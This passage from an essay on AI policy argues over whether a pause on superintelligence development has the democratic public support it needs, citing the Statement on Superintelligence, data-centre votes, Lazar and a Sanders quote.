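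The same reasoning is a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands strong public buy-in before anyone lifts the prohibition but doesn't ask for any before governments impose it. Its supporters could say that people who want to do something dangerous should have to persuade everyone else, as a company has to get permission before it builds a nuclear power station. That seems reasonable for superintelligence, which no company yet sells, but less convincing for a pause that also stops improvements to products many people depend on. Such a pause needs public support of its own. Neither the statement's signatures nor surveys in which most people say AI is moving too fast show that support. The votes on data centres come closer because they were binding, but the voters were deciding about local buildings.

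Lazar's point that a government's authority comes from its own citizens also applies to a halt. Sanders's Senate office quotes him as saying that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", but Congress answers only to the American people. An international agreement would partly include the rest of the world by letting other governments represent their own people, though some of the governments whose agreement matters most, including China's, don't hold free elections.
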